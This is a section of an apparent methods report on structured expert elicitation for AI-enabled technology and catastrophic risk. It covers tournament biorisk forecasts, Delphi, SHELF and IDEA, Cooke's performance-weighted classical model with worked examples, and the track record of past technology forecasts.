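The institute's best-known comparison of specialists and generalists is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of them on biological risk. The participants forecast disasters, argued in teams and forecast again. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports these medians from the survey at the end:

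| Event | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 3% | 0.8% |
| Engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 0.85% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen causes human extinction | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

Extinction here means fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and the extinction forecasts run to 2100. The experts' figure for extinction by an engineered pathogen is a hundred times the superforecasters', but the two groups were much closer on whether such a pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity. The experts' medians imply that about one in three of those catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters' medians imply about one in 80. Possibly no forecaster believed either ratio, since medians of different questions can come from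 different people. The groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about what happens after a terrible pandemic has begun, specifically whether isolated populations survive and whether a pathogen can be lethal enough and still reach them.

Eight of the 14 biorisk experts were graduate students and one was a professor. Six worked on health security, one on synthetic biology and one on bioengineering, so the gap between this group and the generalists should not be read as one between biologists and generalists. The organisers recruited partly through organisations concerned with existential risk and a post on an effective altruism forum, and they expect that their biorisk experts were more worried than attendees of a global health security conference would be. Only seven of the 14 completed the final survey. The median of seven answers is the fourth highest, so the well-known 1 percent is one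 person's answer, with three at or above it and three at or below.

The organisers also feared that participants would write down dangerous ideas, so they kept the questions on extinction and on the death of a tenth of humanity out of the team discussions and asked for numbers without reasons. This was prudent, but as a result nobody can tell whether the experts had a specific pathogen in mind, or whether a virologist would have found a flaw in it.

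Their other answers don't settle the matter. The same experts' median forecast was zero bioweapon attacks by 2050 that would kill more than 100,000 people, whether by states or anyone else. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes, or that they were thinking of routes the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. An interviewer in a secure room could have asked them which explanation was right. Organisers without a secure room can ask about something less sensitive, such as what fraction of trained technicians can carry out a standard technique unsupervised. A laboratory trial that virologists and superforecasters both forecast is a better test of the two groups, because their forecasts can be compared with its result.

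### How well scientists predict experiments

In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked 138 cancer researchers about six published mouse experiments that the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology was repeating. On average, the researchers gave a 75 percent chance that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect and a 50 percent chance that it would match the size of the original effect. Results from five of the repeats were available when the paper came out, and none succeeded on either measure. The researchers' mean Brier score was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. Only about a fifth of them did better than 0.25.

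Researchers did not forecast better in their own specialty. On statistical significance, they scored 0.61 for studies within it and 0.52 for others (lower is better), although the difference could be chance. More widely cited researchers did better, and experts beat trainees on significance, scoring 0.43 against 0.51. The researchers most confident in their forecasts tended to score worst.

But all five repeats failed, so a pessimistic forecaster would have scored well with or without insight. The specialists were more optimistic about their own area, and they would have looked like the better judges if the five had succeeded. Scientists also disputed whether the repeats followed the original methods closely enough, and critics considered two of them uninterpretable. Reviewing the project in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) concluded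 that many findings in cancer research don't reproduce, so the optimism was probably misplaced beyond these five cases too.

Researchers in other fields have had mixed success at forecasting whether studies would replicate. Benjamin and colleagues cite a study in which economists' forecasts correlated with the outcomes and beat a prediction market, where people bet on the result. In a similar study, psychologists' forecasts did neither. The third catalyst question, whether two independent laboratories would confirm the result, requires the same kind of judgment, so an organiser should be wary if every chemist answers 0.9.

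### Interviewing one expert

Suppose the organiser now asks one chemist how many months after January 2028 the confirmation will come, if the team eventually succeeds. The interview starts with the evidence. *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020) describes a SHELF exercise on how a new clinical test would affect hospital admissions, in which the organisers and the experts compiled a dossier of all the relevant numbers before the workshop. For the catalyst, the dossier should include failures, such as how many materials passed a 500-hour test and then failed at 2,000 hours, because a chemist will more easily remember the successes.

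A dossier can also mislead the experts who read it. When LEAP asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, it told its experts that the current share was 2 percent. Their median forecast was 18 percent, nine times that figure. A later version of the source put the starting share at about 4.1 percent, which makes the forecast about four times the starting share. Nobody knows what the experts would have forecast if they had seen the higher figure.

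Next comes practice. SHELF recommends a toy problem, on which experts who have little training in probability can learn what the questions mean. The interviewer might ask how long the best published iridium-free cell has run, get a 90% interval, and reveal the answer. A chemist who misses three such questions out of four will usually widen the next interval without any lecture on overconfidence. (Some methods go further and use test questions to decide how much weight each expert gets.)

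The interviewer then asks for the outer bounds before the central value, because people tend to stay close to a number they already have in mind, which is called anchoring. In a classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. Similarly, a chemist who begins with "about 14 months" will probably set bounds only a little above and below that number. Asking "Suppose it took five years. What went wrong?" works better. If the chemist can easily explain the delay, the upper bound should be near five years or beyond it.

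An expert's first answer can also anchor the next. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for people who run rare-disease trials, warns that experts are likely to use their estimate for one group of patients as an anchor for the other, and advises analysts to treat the two estimates as dependent. The same will happen when a chemist answers first for 2026 AI and then for advanced AI. The organiser could have half the panel answer in the opposite order and see whether the estimated benefit of AI changes.

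Once the chemist has given bounds and a best estimate, the interviewer asks why those might be wrong. The cancer researchers rated their confidence in their forecasts at 77 percent on average, so asking people whether they are sure is a weak check. The interviewer can instead ask the chemist to imagine that it is 2033 and the confirmation came much later than the upper bound, and to explain the delay to a journalist. If the chemist gives a reason they had never considered, such as a shortage of test cells, they should revise the bound.

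Forecasters need more help than this with very small probabilities. Between the first and last surveys of the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by an engineered pathogen fell by a factor of about ten. Some people had dropped out, but the fall was as large among those who answered both times. Four months of argument rarely move a 40 percent forecast to 4 percent. People have little feel for the difference between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and scoring rules barely penalize them for confusing the two. If extinction doesn't happen, the Brier scores for forecasts of 1 percent and 0.01 percent differ by only 0.0001. People also learn slowly from experience, because someone who correctly gives 1 percent to each of a hundred independent events has a 37 percent chance of seeing none of them happen.

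An interviewer can at least replace percentages with frequencies and offer comparisons, such as whether the event is more or less likely than drawing one marked ticket from 10,000. It also helps to ask first for the probability of a milder event, and then for the chance that it gets worse. In the tournament, answers to that second question would have shown the difference between one in three and one in 80.

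The last step is feedback. SHELF's software fits a curve to the expert's answers and draws it on the spot, so the interviewer can check an implication the expert never stated: "This implies a one in four chance that it takes longer than 22 months. Is that what you think?" Without such a check, an organiser can misreport an answer. LEAP asked its experts what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23 percent, and the institute at first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who felt certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose the scenario would give the same answer, while thinking it had almost no chance of being the majority view. Readers pointed this out and the institute changed the wording, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

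### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Suppose five chemists have given best estimates of 10, 12, 14, 15 and 48 months. The chemist who said 48 has seen membranes fail after about 3,000 hours, which published tests are too short to show. A good group method should share that fact with the other four without letting the fifth chemist sway them merely by being the most senior or the loudest.

In a **Delphi**, the experts never meet. Each sends in an answer with reasons, the organiser circulates all the answers and reasons without names, and the experts answer again, usually for two or three rounds. The organiser can then average the final answers or check them for consensus. Anonymity protects a junior chemist from the influence of a famous one, and each can work when it suits them. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) lists this as an advantage of the probabilistic version,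 in which the experts give whole distributions. But the experts can't question each other directly. The other four may read "membrane problems" in a list of comments and be unable to ask which membranes. The fifth chemist, seeing four answers between 10 and 15, may move to 20 just because being alone is uncomfortable. The organiser would then record growing agreement even though the panel had lost its best information.

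**SHELF** puts the experts in a room with a facilitator who specialises in elicitation. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) lists the main steps. The experts first write down their own distributions privately, then reveal them, explain their reasoning and discuss the differences. Finally they agree on one distribution, and the organiser keeps a written record. The agreed distribution should express what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing the evidence and hearing the discussion, and it need not match any expert's own opinion. Such an observer might think the membrane problem has a one in four chance of affecting this cell, and so put three quarters of the probability around 13 months and the rest around 48. All five chemists could accept that without giving up their own views, whereas a compromise at 20 months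 would describe an outcome that none of them expects.

SHELF depends heavily on the facilitator. If the facilitator fails to draw out a quiet expert or slow down a confident one, the whole group will end up endorsing the confident expert's opinion. Busy scientists are also hard to bring together for a workshop. But meeting in private is an advantage for hazardous subjects, provided the organisers also keep the record secure.

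**IDEA** stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. The experts study the question and answer it privately, discuss the reasons for their differences, and then answer privately again. The organiser combines the second answers by a formula, so nobody has to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rank emerging issues in biological engineering, kept the scores anonymous in both rounds to avoid peer pressure. IDEA also has its own way of asking for a quantity, in four steps:

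1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Because of the fourth step, experts can choose a range first and then say how confident they are in it, so they don't have to work out where their 5% quantile lies. Confidence differs from person to person, so the organiser stretches or shrinks each range to a common level. Suppose a chemist gives a low of 6 months, a high of 30 and a best estimate of 12, with 60% confidence. To get a 90% interval, the usual rule multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower end becomes 12 − 6 × 1.5 = 3 months and the upper end becomes 12 + 18 × 1.5 = 39 months.

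That rule is convenient but probably widens ranges too little. If a person's beliefs follow a bell curve, a 60% range must become almost twice as wide to cover 90%, and widening it by half covers only about 79%. The rule therefore reintroduces a little of the overconfidence that the method is meant to reduce, and more when experts report low confidence.

The result also depends on the formula used to combine the answers. The *Primer* describes averaging the experts' lower, best and upper values, or mixing their whole distributions in equal parts. If one chemist's range is 4 to 8 months and another's is 20 to 28, averaging gives 12 to 18, which both consider wrong. Mixing keeps two separate peaks, which show the disagreement. The *Primer* reports mixed evidence on which performs better, and recommends averaging mainly for its simplicity. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025),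 which applies IDEA to AI risks, takes the median of the first-round answers to limit the effect of outliers. For the five chemists the median is 14 months, and it would still be 14 if the fifth had said 480. That higher estimate would then matter only if the discussion persuaded the other chemists.

Few studies compare the methods. The bioengineering scan cites evidence that sharing information makes Delphi-style forecasts more accurate, and early studies in which IDEA did well against prediction markets. According to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, IDEA groups have accurately predicted which research findings would replicate. They appear to have done much better than the cancer researchers, who answered alone, but the groups judged different findings, so discussion may not be the reason. IDEA also has a statistical weakness. *Reconciliation of expert priors*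 notes that IDEA's formulas normally treat the experts' judgments as independent, which they are not after a group discussion. If the organiser also weights experts by past performance, one person can end up with all the weight.

IDEA or SHELF seems the better choice for the catalyst, because one expert may know a fact that decides the answer, and the other experts need to be able to ask about it. Delphi suits panels with hundreds of members better.

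### A Delphi with 272 AI experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi of that size. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks from AI in three rounds, and 214 of them completed all three. For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic" ones. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers, the anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments.

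Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and 84 rated "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". On average, they put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21 percent without new safeguards and 12 percent with them. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy.

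The 21 percent figure is of little use to a chemist or biologist. The category includes malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so one expert may have been thinking of a pandemic and another of a costly computer worm. Panelists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes them as risk managers at banks and other large companies, staff of government AI safety institutes, university researchers and policymakers. They can know a lot about how companies test their models, how criminals already use AI and which safeguards are likely to survive competition. But the criteria didn't require them to know how hard it is to make a virus spread more easily or to keep a nerve agent stable in storage.

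The way participants were selected could push the estimates up. Saeri and colleagues sent 826 tracked invitations and got 163 completed surveys, and they also accepted people who nominated themselves. They acknowledge that such volunteers may worry more than their peers, and that people may worry most about the risks they work on. They chose specialists anyway because generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. That is a reasonable argument for using specialists to rank the risks, but a weaker one for using them to estimate probabilities.

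The answer format may have added to the effect. On average, the experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe even with safeguards, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people. They may believe this, but someone dividing 100 whole points among five boxes can't express a probability between 0 and 1 percent. A single point in the last box is a hundred times the superforecasters' 2022 figure for extinction by an engineered pathogen. Because the study reports means, a few very high answers can also raise the result even when many experts answer zero.

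The published breakdown of the panel covers region, gender, type of employer and area of AI risk, but not scientific training. The survey could have included a question on whether the 84 panelists had ever worked in a chemistry or biology laboratory. If panelists with laboratory experience gave 5 percent and the others gave 25 percent, the difference would matter to a government deciding how to regulate DNA synthesis.

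## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

When chemists on a panel disagree, the organiser can compare their job titles and publications or test them on questions from their own field. Roger Cooke, a mathematician formerly at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to weight experts by their results on such a test. He called it the classical model, by analogy with classical hypothesis testing. Scientists have used it to study volcanic eruptions, melting ice sheets and food poisoning.

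The test consists of seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know but the experts do not. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes one from a study of food-borne illness. US meat inspectors took 11,277 samples of raw ground beef in 2016, and 48 experts had to estimate how many tested positive for Salmonella. The answer was 200. The organisers wanted to find out whether the experts could judge how uncertain they were, and did not expect them to know the number.

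### Scoring calibration

Experts give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each seed question, which divide the possible values into four ranges. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, 5 percent of the true values should fall in the lowest range in the long run, 45 percent in each of the middle two and 5 percent in the highest. For N questions, let sᵢ be the share of true values that fell in range i, and pᵢ the expected share. The mismatch between them is:

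I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

I(s, p) is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. An empty range adds nothing to the sum. If the expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, 2N × I(s, p) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a variable with that distribution exceeds the expert's value, which is the chance that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

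Suppose expert A answers ten seed questions, and the true values fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 times in the four ranges. Then:

I(s, p) = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.075

Multiplying by 2N, which is 20, gives 1.50. A chi-square variable exceeds that value 68 percent of the time, so Expert A scores 0.68. The highest possible score on ten questions is 0.83, for a split of 1, 4, 4 and 1.

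For Expert B, the true values fall in the four ranges 3, 2, 2 and 3 times, so six of the ten lie outside B's 90% intervals. I(s, p) is 0.75, 2N × I(s, p) is 15.0, and the score is about 0.002.

An expert can also score badly when every 90% interval contains the true value. If all ten true values fall between the expert's 5% quantile and median, the score is only 0.001 because the expert's median estimates are always too high.

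### From scores to weights

The information score measures how narrowly an expert concentrates probability. For each question, the organiser takes the smallest interval that contains the true value and every expert's quantiles, and extends it by 10 percent at each end. The expert's quantiles divide this interval into four parts. If rᵢ is the share of its width in part i, then:

Information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

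The organiser averages this over the seed questions. Suppose one question asks how many hours a certain electrolyser cell ran before it failed, and the extended interval runs from 0 to 1,000 hours. Expert A answers 200, 400 and 700, so the shares of the interval's width are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and the information is 0.39. Expert B answers 300, 400 and 500, which gives 1.15, and expert C answers 250, 400 and 600, which gives 0.67. To keep the example simple, assume these figures are also the experts' averages over all ten questions.

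An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information, except that anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight. With a cut-off of 0.05, the three experts' weights are:

| Expert | True values in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 80% |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0 |
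| C | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 20% |

Expert B has by far the narrowest intervals, but would get less than 1 percent of the weight even without the cut-off. Halving an interval adds only about 0.6 to the information score, so B would have to halve every interval more than 200 times to match A, without missing any more true values. Cooke designed the model to work this way. As he explains in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (2022), calibration scores within a panel vary by several orders of magnitude, while information scores typically vary by less than a factor of three. Information therefore matters mainly between experts with similar calibration.

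The cut-off is meant to encourage honesty, because with it experts get their highest expected long-run score only by stating the quantiles they believe. The theory doesn't determine where to put the cut-off. Organisers usually try different values, score each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the best. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Some organisers instead fix the cut-off at 0.05 or 0.01, or set it so low that every expert gets some weight.

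### Combining the same answers in different ways

Now suppose the three experts estimate how many months after January 2028 two laboratories will confirm the iridium-free catalyst, if the team eventually succeeds. The table shows their quantiles and four ways to combine them.

| | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10 | 24 | 60 |
| Expert B | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Expert C | 20 | 28 | 41 |
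| Average of the quantiles | 14 | 22 | 39 |
| Median of the quantiles | 12 | 24 | 41 |
| Average of the probabilities, equal weights | 11 | 21 | 55 |
| Average of the probabilities, weights from the seed questions | 10 | 26 | 59 |

Averaging the probabilities means mixing the experts' whole distributions. Here probability is spread evenly between neighbouring quantiles, and the tails end at 5 and 65 months. The probability that the confirmation has come by month 39 is 69 percent for A, 97 percent for B and 88 percent for C. The average is 85 percent, which leaves a 15 percent chance of a longer wait. Averaging the quantiles instead gives a 5 percent chance, a large difference to anyone deciding how long to fund the project.

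The difference arises because an interval made from averaged quantiles is as wide as the experts' intervals are on average, however much the experts disagree. Cooke and colleagues call averaging quantiles "a very common and rather severe mistake". In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (2022), Cooke tested it on the seed questions of 49 studies. Averaged quantiles had a calibration score below 0.05 in 28 studies, compared with two for averaged probabilities with equal weights. The comparison is fair because neither method uses the seed answers.

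But Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, found that averaging quantiles worked better for professional economists' forecasts of growth and inflation. Both results may be right. Economists who forecast next year's inflation have mostly seen the same data, so their disagreement may be largely noise. Experts on advanced AI can expect completely different things, and averaging their quantiles discards much of the uncertainty. Averaging probabilities therefore seems safer for them.

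*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the median of experts' probabilities is better calibrated than their average when the experts are independent and well calibrated. Few panels meet that condition. About three quarters of the 530 experts in Cooke and colleagues' collection have calibration scores below 0.05.

Even an organiser who wants only one number should ask experts for ranges. For the ground beef question, averaging the 48 experts' medians gave 533, but averaging their distributions and taking the median gave a number close to the true value of 200. Across 570 seed questions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from averaging distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from averaging them with performance weights. The second ratio overstates the benefit of performance weighting because the weights came from the same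 questions.

### Do the weights help on new questions?

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that early tests of the classical model judged the weighted combination on the same seed questions that had set the weights, and by the same formula, calibration × information. A fair test needs new questions, but the answers to a panel's real questions rarely arrive in time. Researchers therefore set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

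The decision analyst Robert Clemen, who raised the problem in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), tested performance weights by leaving out one seed question at a time. They beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke replied that the test was biased, and later gave an example in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013). One expert says a coin has an 80 percent chance of heads, and another says 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weight and their combined forecast is 50 percent. If a researcher leaves out one tail, the expert who favours heads has the better record and gets four times the weight. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68 percent, and the researcher then scores it on the missing tail. Leaving out a head instead lowers the forecast to 32 percent, which is then scored on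 the missing head. The objection is convincing, because leaving out any question shifts weight to the experts who answered it badly.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using 80 percent of each study's seed questions and tested them on the other 20 percent, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better on average than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, with 580 seed questions, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur about once in five million tries.

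The weights mostly improve information. On the held-out questions, the weighted combinations had a mean calibration score of 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights, but their intervals were much narrower. Which is better depends on the decision, and a government preparing for the worst plausible pandemic might prefer the wider intervals. Weighting also helped more when the panel included a well-calibrated expert. Where the best panelist's calibration score was above 0.5, the weighted combination's product of calibration and information was 2.1 times that of equal weights, compared with 1.2 times on other panels.

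These tests still use Cooke's own measure of success. Colson and Cooke also report an earlier study that measured whether the combined median was closer to the true value, and performance weights did better in 74 percent of 75 million comparisons. Those comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they reuse the seed questions of 62 studies in different splits. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, used simulated experts and a standard penalty for inaccurate quantiles. Performance weights lowered the penalty on new questions by 16 to 19 percent when every expert kept some weight. With the usual optimised cut-off, they lowered it by 6 percent at best and once made it slightly worse. Calleo made some of the simulated experts badly calibrated, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to real panels, but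 the result is a reason not to give one or two people all the weight.

Clemen also asked whether the model encourages honesty on each individual question, since the calibration score depends only on the totals. Cooke replied in *Response to discussants* (2008) that rules which reward honesty on single forecasts can favour the wrong expert. He imagined two people who forecast rain for 1,000 days. When the first gives a 5 percent chance, it rains on 5 percent of those days, when the first gives 15 percent, it rains on 15 percent, and so on. The second uses the same percentages equally often, but it never rains when the forecast is below 50 percent and always rains when it is above. The second forecaster is miscalibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17. Cooke thinks this discredits such scores. But the second forecaster is more useful to anyone deciding whether to carry an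 umbrella, because their forecasts are never on the wrong side of 50 percent, and the calibration score does not measure that ability.

Most studies use only about ten test questions. Cooke calculated that an expert whose 90% intervals contain only 60% of true values would outscore a perfectly calibrated expert 24% of the time with five questions and 14% of the time with ten. Even with 50 questions, scores can't reliably distinguish a perfectly calibrated expert from one whose intervals contain 80% of true values.

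The weights can therefore be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 16 seed questions, researchers recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13. Eight of the 20 experts got some weight at least once, and seven of those eight ranged from no weight to all of it, depending on which three questions the researchers left out. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* describes the objection of Bolger and Rowe, who argue that equal weights at least avoid this uncertainty.

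Still, the differences between experts reflect more than luck. Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel's answers at random among its members 1,000 times. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95 percent of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies. It did in 20. Overconfident experts seem to be consistently overconfident, so even a short test can identify the worst of them.

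### Seed questions for AI-enabled technology

Cooke and colleagues suggest treating the real question as an experiment that nobody can practically do, then looking for similar experiments that someone has done but not published. For the catalyst, a laboratory might have unpublished records of 15 iridium-free cells, and the panel could estimate how many hours each one ran. The organiser could score the answers the same day. Members of that laboratory could not take the test. The organiser should use every cell from a given period, published or not, because failures are more likely to stay unpublished, and a test based only on unpublished results could make a pessimist look well calibrated.

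Questions about forthcoming trials are useful because nobody can look up the results. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal seed question as one whose answer is unknown when the experts respond but becomes known later. An organiser could ask what percentage of patients will respond to an AI-designed drug in a trial that reports within six months, or what percentage of novices will finish a laboratory task with an AI model's help. The organiser can't calculate the weights until the results are in, and trials are often late.

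Neither kind of question tests whether an expert understands AI. An organiser could test that by asking what score the next model from a named company will get on a chemistry test, or how many experiments an AI-run laboratory will complete in a month without human help. A chemist may do badly on these questions and still know more than anyone about catalysts. It therefore makes sense to weight AI researchers by their answers to the AI questions when they estimate how capable AI will be, and chemists by their answers to the chemistry questions when they estimate what a given AI could achieve.

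AI test scores are especially likely to move together. If a new model is much better than expected, its results on ten tests will probably all be above the experts' medians, and the ten questions will provide little more information than one. An expert who always overrates AI would look well calibrated that year, as a pessimist would have on the five failed repeats of cancer experiments. Calleo found that 21 related questions in a study of political violence carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. By Calleo's formula, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.5, they can't carry more information than about seven independent questions, however many are asked. An organiser would do better to ask about several companies' models, different abilities and different months.

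The main weakness is still that accuracy on near-term questions may not carry over to technologies that nobody has built. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if experts' scores depend on something particular to the seed questions, the results might not extend to the real ones. Their tests can't rule this out, because they use performance on some seed questions to predict performance on other, similar ones. An electrochemist who has watched hundreds of cells fail can be well calibrated about how long they last, but no chemist has had similar practice predicting what a team could do with the AI agents in the catalyst question.

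Seed questions are closer to some parts of the catalyst question than to others. Those about cell lifetimes are good evidence of who can judge whether a finished catalyst would pass the 5,000-hour test. They are much weaker evidence of who can judge whether a suitable material exists, so equal weights are easier to defend there. For any part, the organiser can calculate the combined answer with both equal and performance weights. In the example, equal weights give a 90% interval of 11 to 55 months and performance weights give 10 to 59, so a funder would plan for much the same wait with either.

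## How numerical forecasts of technology by scientists turned out

Old forecasts can test whether experts foresee technologies that nobody has built yet, which seed questions can't do. Scientists and engineers have been predicting when inventions would arrive since the 1960s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. A forecast can be wrong about whether a technology will ever work, or just about when. Scorers often check only whether the technology arrived, so a forecast that was off by thirty years can count as a success.

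### RAND's forecasts of 1964

RAND, a Californian research organisation, developed the Delphi method while studying the military uses of future technology. According to *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016), its researchers also worked on combining horse-racing tipsters' forecasts, which they could check within a day. Their first published Delphi study included forecasts up to fifty years ahead.

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people and got answers from 82, just over half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, and each answered four questionnaires. The science panel first listed breakthroughs that the world needed and that seemed feasible within 50 years. The experts then gave the probability that each of the 49 listed breakthroughs would arrive in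 each of several periods. From these answers, the organisers worked out the year by which each expert thought the chance of a breakthrough reached 50 percent, and reported the median year and the range covering the middle half of the panel.

| Forecast | Median year | Middle half of experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | In service by 1969 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No power plant yet |
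| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not achieved |
| Machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not by 2000 |
| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not achieved |

The ranges show how much the experts disagreed with each other, not how unsure each one was, so they understate the uncertainty. Some panels also gave the year by which they were 90 percent confident, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50 percent year. The median estimate put fusion 22 years away, so at that ratio the experts would have been 90 percent confident of having it by about 2004.

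Over successive rounds, the experts' typical range shrank to five eighths of its first width, but their forecasts did not always become more accurate. At one stage, the IQ question had a median of 1995 and a range of 1985–2025. Gordon and Helmer then explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could answer printed questions in English, and the median moved to 1990 and the range to 1984–2000. AI systems that could answer such a variety of written questions came in the 2020s, so the clearer wording moved the median further from the correct date.

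The population panel erred in the other direction, expecting 5.1 billion people in 2000 when there were about 6.1 billion. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the panel's forecast was well below a simple extrapolation of past growth. Growth of 2 percent a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have given 6.4 billion, which is much closer to the actual figure.

The space panel was wrong mainly about what governments would pay for. Its forecasts implied a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and people on Mars by 2000. All of this was physically possible. The panel's ranges for the next 15 years were very narrow, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable the specialists expected to follow. But the United States cut its spending on space after reaching the Moon, and rocket engineers had no special knowledge of what Congress would do.

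### What counts as a success

Gordon later made what he called a "cursory" list of the study's hits and misses. He counted fusion, weather control, general immunisation and the landing on Mars among the misses, and organ transplants, X-ray lasers, automated translation and oral contraceptives among the hits. The pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960, so forecasting effective and inexpensive contraception for 1970 took little foresight. The science panel expected automated translators in the first half of the 1970s, but most people didn't have useful ones until decades later. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), an informal review for RAND, also counts translation as a success without mentioning the date.

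Gordon also counts "centralized data banks" as a hit, but Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* uses the original item, a central data store with wide access, as an example of a forecast too imprecise to judge. Gordon and Helmer themselves admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous. Ten years later, Harold Sackman reviewed the method for RAND in *Delphi Assessment* (1974) and called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

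Scoring is stricter when the forecast has a deadline. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. They agreed with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that eight judges later found that only about 45 percent had come true. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, far more than in other fields.

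New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a separate analysis of 310 forecasts. There too, forecasts about computers and autonomous systems were more accurate than those about other technologies, and quantitative methods beat the alternatives. Computing was probably easier to forecast because chips improved at a steady rate for decades, whereas forecasters had no similar trend for fusion or vaccines. They could extend the chip trend and ask what a machine a thousand times faster could do.

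### Japan's surveys since 1971

Japan has run a national Delphi survey on science and technology about every five years since 1971. NISTEP, the government institute now responsible for it, published another in 2020. Over two rounds, respondents judge when each of several hundred topics will become reality, up to 30 years ahead. The 1971 survey had 644 topics and 2,482 responses; by 1992 there were 1,149 topics.

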